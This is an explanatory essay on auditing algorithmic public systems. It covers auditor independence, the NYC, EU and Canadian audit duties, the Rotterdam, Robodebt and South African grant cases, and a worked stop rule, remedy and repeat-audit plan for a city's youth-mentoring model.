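Auditors who want another contract have a reason to go easy on whoever awards it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire their own auditors to measure their air and water pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of the readings repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. These changes happened together, so the experiment can't show how much the change in payment alone contributed.

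The city can copy most of this. The council's audit committee picks the auditors, pays them a fixed fee from its own budget and signs a three-year contract with them, so that nobody can drop them over one bad report. A second firm repeats a small sample of the interviews and file checks. Councillors, the panel of teenagers and parents, and the programme director get the report on the same day. The auditors publish a version without personal details a month later.

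The contract should also list what the auditors may see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's audit rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to an algorithm and what evidence to collect. An auditor who needs the client's goodwill will probably accept whatever the client offers. Journalists and academics who fund their own audits don't depend on that goodwill, but they usually see much less.

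### Four legal duties, as of December 2026

Few organisations have to audit for effects on a community. Four of the best-known duties differ widely in what they reach:

| Duty | Status | Who does the checking | Does it reach second-order effects on communities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools | Enforced since July 2023 | An independent auditor whom the employer hires | No. It compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity |
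| The EU's Digital Services Act, on very large platforms and search engines | Applied to the first of them in August 2023 | The company assesses its own risks, and an auditor it pays checks its compliance | Yes, including effects on elections, public health and children |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment under the EU's AI Act | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | The organisation that uses the system | Partly. It covers groups likely to be affected, but only through harms that somebody foresees |
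| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Binding on federal departments since April 2020 | The department that wants the system | Partly. It asks about effects on communities, but does not measure them |

New York's law covers employers who use software to screen applicants or decide on promotions. They must commission an audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the companies that did, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains.

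Few audits have appeared. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking and found 116, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The other companies have not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it, the problem that gives *Null Compliance* (2024) its title.

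The audits that do exist are hard to use. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier one. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very unequal result and still comply. And many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men (50%) and 170 of 400 women (42.5%). The ratio is 0.85, above the usual 80% benchmark. But another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and 60 of them advanced. If all 200 were women, the rate for women would be 230 of 600, or 38%, and the ratio would fall to 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often hide a result below the benchmark.

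Enforcement was weak at first. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The responsible department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. Three-quarters of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

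Even perfect enforcement would miss second-order effects. If people learn that a tool rejects applicants with career gaps, mothers returning to work may stop applying. The audit counts only those who apply, so women's selection rate relative to men's could even improve.

The Digital Services Act imposes the broadest duties. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the risks that their design and recommendations pose to fundamental rights, public debate, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Such an assessment ought to cover effects like the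 rise in late-night use after the Chinese sleep-reminder campaign. But the Act doesn't require a randomised trial, and without one the platform might have reported the reminders as a measure that protects users' health. Independent researchers can apply for platforms' internal data, which gives them a chance to find such a mistake.

The AI Act places the relevant duty mainly on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must complete an assessment that describes how they will use it, which groups it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what people can do if things go wrong. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists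 the other changes. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the decision to keep the assessments, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that organisations may now refer to their data protection assessments for part of the work, which could narrow what they examine. A data protection assessment starts from the people whose data a system processes. In the city, it would probably overlook the younger children who lost their sports hall, because the model holds no data on them.

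Canada's assessment is a published questionnaire of more than 100 questions. The answers place a system on one of four levels, according to how seriously and how permanently it could affect the rights, health or economic interests of individuals or communities. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside peer review and a human who makes the final decision. The weakness is that departments assess their own systems. If a department reports enough safeguards, the tool lowers the system's risk score, which can move the system from the third level to the second without anyone checking that the safeguards work.

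None of the four would make the city count exclusions among teenagers who never had a mentor.

### Should an audit ask who set the goal?

A hospital system that predicts medical cost instead of medical need could pass a fairness test that measures only how well it predicts cost for each group. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use this case in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* to argue that audits start too late, after somebody has chosen the goal. They call the result *bias laundering*, whether or not anyone intended it: a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, then is presented to the public with an auditor's approval.

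Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit of a consequential system to answer four questions. Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider? Who controls the data, the model and the contract, and could the organisation leave its supplier without losing essential records? Who benefits, and who bears the burden of errors, including the hours people spend on paperwork and appeals? Who can contest a decision, reach a person with the authority to change it and get a remedy in time? These questions could go into existing assessments and contracts without a new regulator. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to influence the goal before launch, whereas the AI Act only encourages organisations to involve them "where appropriate".

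Narrow audits have the advantage of being enforceable. The Comptroller's staff could count 17 potential problems in New York because the law lists what an audit summary must contain. If the law had asked whether each employer's hiring goals were legitimate, employers would have said yes, and inspectors would have had no specific requirement to check. A vague duty can also help an organisation that wants to look responsible, since writing a few pages about stakeholders takes less work than changing a model.

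This reply applies more to the first question than to the others. Councillors, not auditors, should decide whether the city tries to reduce exclusions at all. But an auditor can check whether a dated record of the alternatives exists, whether the contract gives the city the model's change history, how many hours an appeal takes a family, and how many appeals succeed. A regulator could fine an organisation for failing to report these facts, though New York's experience shows that even a narrow duty needs enforcement. It is probably better to turn as much of the power test as possible into factual checks of this kind, and to leave the legitimacy of the goal to people whom voters can remove.

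The city already has most of the answers in its written statement and principle table, but it lacks a count of successful challenges. If 60 families dispute their recommendations and the city changes none, the recommendations may all have been right, or the city may have ignored the families' objections. The auditors should read the 60 files to find out.

### What happened when harm came to light

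Governments responded differently to warnings about three public systems, in Rotterdam, Australia and South Africa. Only Rotterdam's used machine learning. The other two applied fixed rules to data from banks and government records, but they raise the same problem of officials treating automated output as fact.

From 2017 Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud or error. In April 2021 the city's Court of Audit warned that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it later that year. Outsiders learned the details only in March 2023, when Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* published their tests of the model itself. In those tests, being a woman, being a parent and speaking little Dutch each raised a person's risk score.

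Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what that person had declared while on benefits. A woman might earn A$26,000 from July to December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June. Her income would average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would calculate that she had failed to declare that amount each fortnight while on benefits. She would then have to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

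Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this would be unlawful without a change in the law. By January 2017 recipients were publicly collecting their stories. That March Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. An appeal would have risked a binding judgment against the whole scheme, and the tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind. So a person could win an appeal while the department kept sending letters to everyone else. The government stopped using averaging as sole proof only in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2021 that court found the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The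 government had by then agreed to refund the money and pay compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The South African case concerns a monthly grant, now R370 (about $23), for adults with almost no income. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and an automated check of their bank account overrode other evidence. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the check could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for somebody else. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month, according to the High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Automation wasn't the only cause, because the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350. A settlement later raised the limit to R624.

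Wrongful refusals are harder to count. In the High Court, the two organisations that sued, a think tank and the campaign #PayTheGrants, relied on researchers' estimate that 35% of eligible people had been turned away. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that on appeal they cited a database error rate of 33% and the rejection of 99% of applicants' appeals. These are the claimants' figures, not the court's findings. The 99% figure is weak evidence of whether the original refusals were right, because people who appealed could not submit new evidence. The government conceded in court that this made the appeals too narrow.

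The refusals also led to budget cuts, because the Treasury treated the low number of approvals as a reason to budget for fewer people. It cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion, and the following year to R33.6 billion. The claimants say the last amount covers only about eight million people, although the government itself estimated that 18.3 million fell below the income limit.

The organisations went to court in July 2023, and in January 2025 the High Court declared the online-only rule and the automated checks invalid. The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, judges were still asking whether it was fair to require online applications from people too poor to own a phone, and the Treasury warned that a wider grant could cost R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). Three months later the court had not ruled, and the government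 was holding back its plan for a permanent income grant until it did (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

| | Rotterdam | Robodebt | South African grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 30,000 on welfare | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | Disputed. The claimants' estimate implies millions |
| Who raised the alarm | The city's Court of Audit | Government lawyers, recipients, a tribunal member | A think tank and a campaign group |
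| Public warning or lawsuit | April 2021 | January 2017 | July 2023 |
| End of the practice | Later in 2021 | November 2019 | No final ruling by late November 2026 |

The cost of stopping may explain why official auditors appear to get faster results than claimants. Rotterdam could drop its model at little cost, and Amsterdam, which ended its welfare pilot within months, also had little to lose. Australia had to give up a large expected saving, and South Africa faces a bill in the billions. A government is likely to move slowly when stopping is expensive, so an organisation should decide what would make it stop before its budget depends on the system.

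### A stop rule with numbers

A *stop rule* sets in advance the result at which the organisation must pause or withdraw a system. Some stop rules need no statistics. For example, if a single exclusion letter mentions that a family refused mentoring, the city suspends new placements at that school the same day. But most early signs can also occur when nothing is wrong, so the city has to choose how many should trigger a stop.

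Take the harm path on which trouble spreads in the mentoring groups. Each month a youth worker draws 100 of the 1,000 mentored teenagers at random and counts those who skipped a lesson together with someone from their group. She rings the school to rule out flu and dental appointments, which is why she doesn't check all 1,000. In the first weeks, before the groups could have changed much, the figure was 5%, mostly pupils who were friends already. The council decides that 10% would be unacceptable. It compares four rules for ten school months:

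| Pause the groups if the count is | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Average wait for the alarm if the true rate is 10% | Expected exclusions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 75% | 1.3 months | 2.9 |
| 10 or more | 25% | 1.8 months | 2.2 |
| 12 or more | 4% | 3.4 months | 3.4 |
| 8 or more, and again 8 or more in a second sample a week later | 15% | 1.8 months | 2.0 |

The first three rows show the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection. With a true rate of 5%, a sample of 100 contains eight or more such teenagers in 12.8% of months, so the chance of at least one false alarm in ten months is about 75% (1 − 0.872¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Raising the limit to 12 nearly eliminates false alarms, but a real problem then goes undetected for more than three months on average.

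The last column is based on guesses. A false alarm means two weeks without mentoring, which allows 2.5 of the 50 exclusions that the programme would otherwise prevent in a year. Each month of undetected trouble causes two extra exclusions. The council puts the chance of such trouble at 50%. With a limit of 10, the expected number of extra exclusions is therefore 0.5 × 0.28 × 2.5 ≈ 0.35 from false alarms and 0.5 × 1.8 × 2 = 1.8 from delay, or about 2.2 in total. If the council put the chance of trouble at only 10%, a limit of 12 would lead to fewer expected exclusions than a limit of 10.

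Even with the extra week, the rule in the last row takes about as long to detect a real problem as a limit of 10. It gives fewer false alarms because a second sample has to confirm the first. In a normal year the youth worker would have to draw the second sample only once or twice. The council adopts this rule. Friends skip lessons together, so real counts will vary more than these calculations assume, and the city should redo the calculations with its first term's records.

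### Who can stop the system, and what happens meanwhile

The programme director answers for the number of completed placements, so she shouldn't be the only one who can call a halt. Carney could cancel one debt but not the scheme. The city therefore spreads the power to stop:

- Any caseworker can hold a single placement, without asking anyone.
- The lead auditor can pause part of the programme for two weeks, and must do so when a stop rule is met.
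- The panel of teenagers and parents can force a public council debate within ten days.
- Only the council can restart what the auditor has paused, and it has to publish its reasons.

It adds a rule that would have helped in Australia. Whenever the city upholds a family's complaint, someone must search the records within a month for other families with the same problem, whether or not they complained.

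Pausing the groups can also do harm, because a boy who trusts his mentor and suddenly hears nothing may decide that the city has given up on him. The groups therefore stop meeting, but each mentor calls every member once a week. Caseworkers send no new names to the groups, and teachers' nominations go to a waiting list. The data team stops retraining the model and saves a copy of it and its logs, so that later repairs don't destroy the evidence. In a welfare system, the equivalent is to keep paying people while their cases are under review.

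### Notice and remedy

The city writes to the 1,000 families within ten working days of a confirmed finding. It sends the letter to their homes rather than through the school, because a teacher who handed it out would learn who is on the list. In the letter, the city explains what went wrong, what it has stopped and whom to call. Families don't have to prove that the programme caused their trouble.

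A remedy should undo the particular harm as far as possible. If a wrong fact put a girl on the list, the city should correct her file and tell every school and service that received the old version. If a head teacher relied on the score when he excluded a boy, the city should ask for a fresh decision by somebody who hasn't seen the score. Pupils who missed lessons as a result should get tutoring.

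People outside the programme are harder to compensate, because nobody can tell which of a mentored boy's friends would have skipped school anyway. The city can help them as a group. If the harm is concentrated in three schools, the city can pay for a counsellor in each whom any pupil can see. Some pupils who were never harmed will also benefit, but that seems reasonable, since the city then doesn't have to identify those who were.

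### Repair, withdrawal and a repeat audit

The council should repair the programme only if the auditors can name a cause that the repair would remove. If trouble spread because sessions had too little structure, planned activities may be enough. If it spread because the model groups a neighbourhood's riskiest teenagers together, the groups have to change. The repaired programme also has to do better than teachers' nominations, which the written statement named as the alternative. Because a team that has spent years on a model can always ask for one more term, the council decides in advance to withdraw the list after two failed repairs, even if the developers think a third would work.

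A repeat audit has to cover the groups and outcomes that looked fine the first time, because a repair can shift harm to them. Amsterdam's corrected model, for example, began to wrongly flag more women than men. The repeat audit should also use new cases and preferably be done by a different firm.

Confirming that a repair worked takes a larger sample than raising the alarm did. Suppose the youth worker checks 100 teenagers after the repair and finds five who skipped lessons with their group. The true rate could be from about 2% to 11%, so although 5% looks like a return to normal, the unacceptable 10% is still possible. If she checks 400 and finds 20, the range narrows to about 3% to 8%. The council can let the groups meet again on a trial basis after the first 100, with weekly checks, and lift the pause permanently only after she has checked the other 300.
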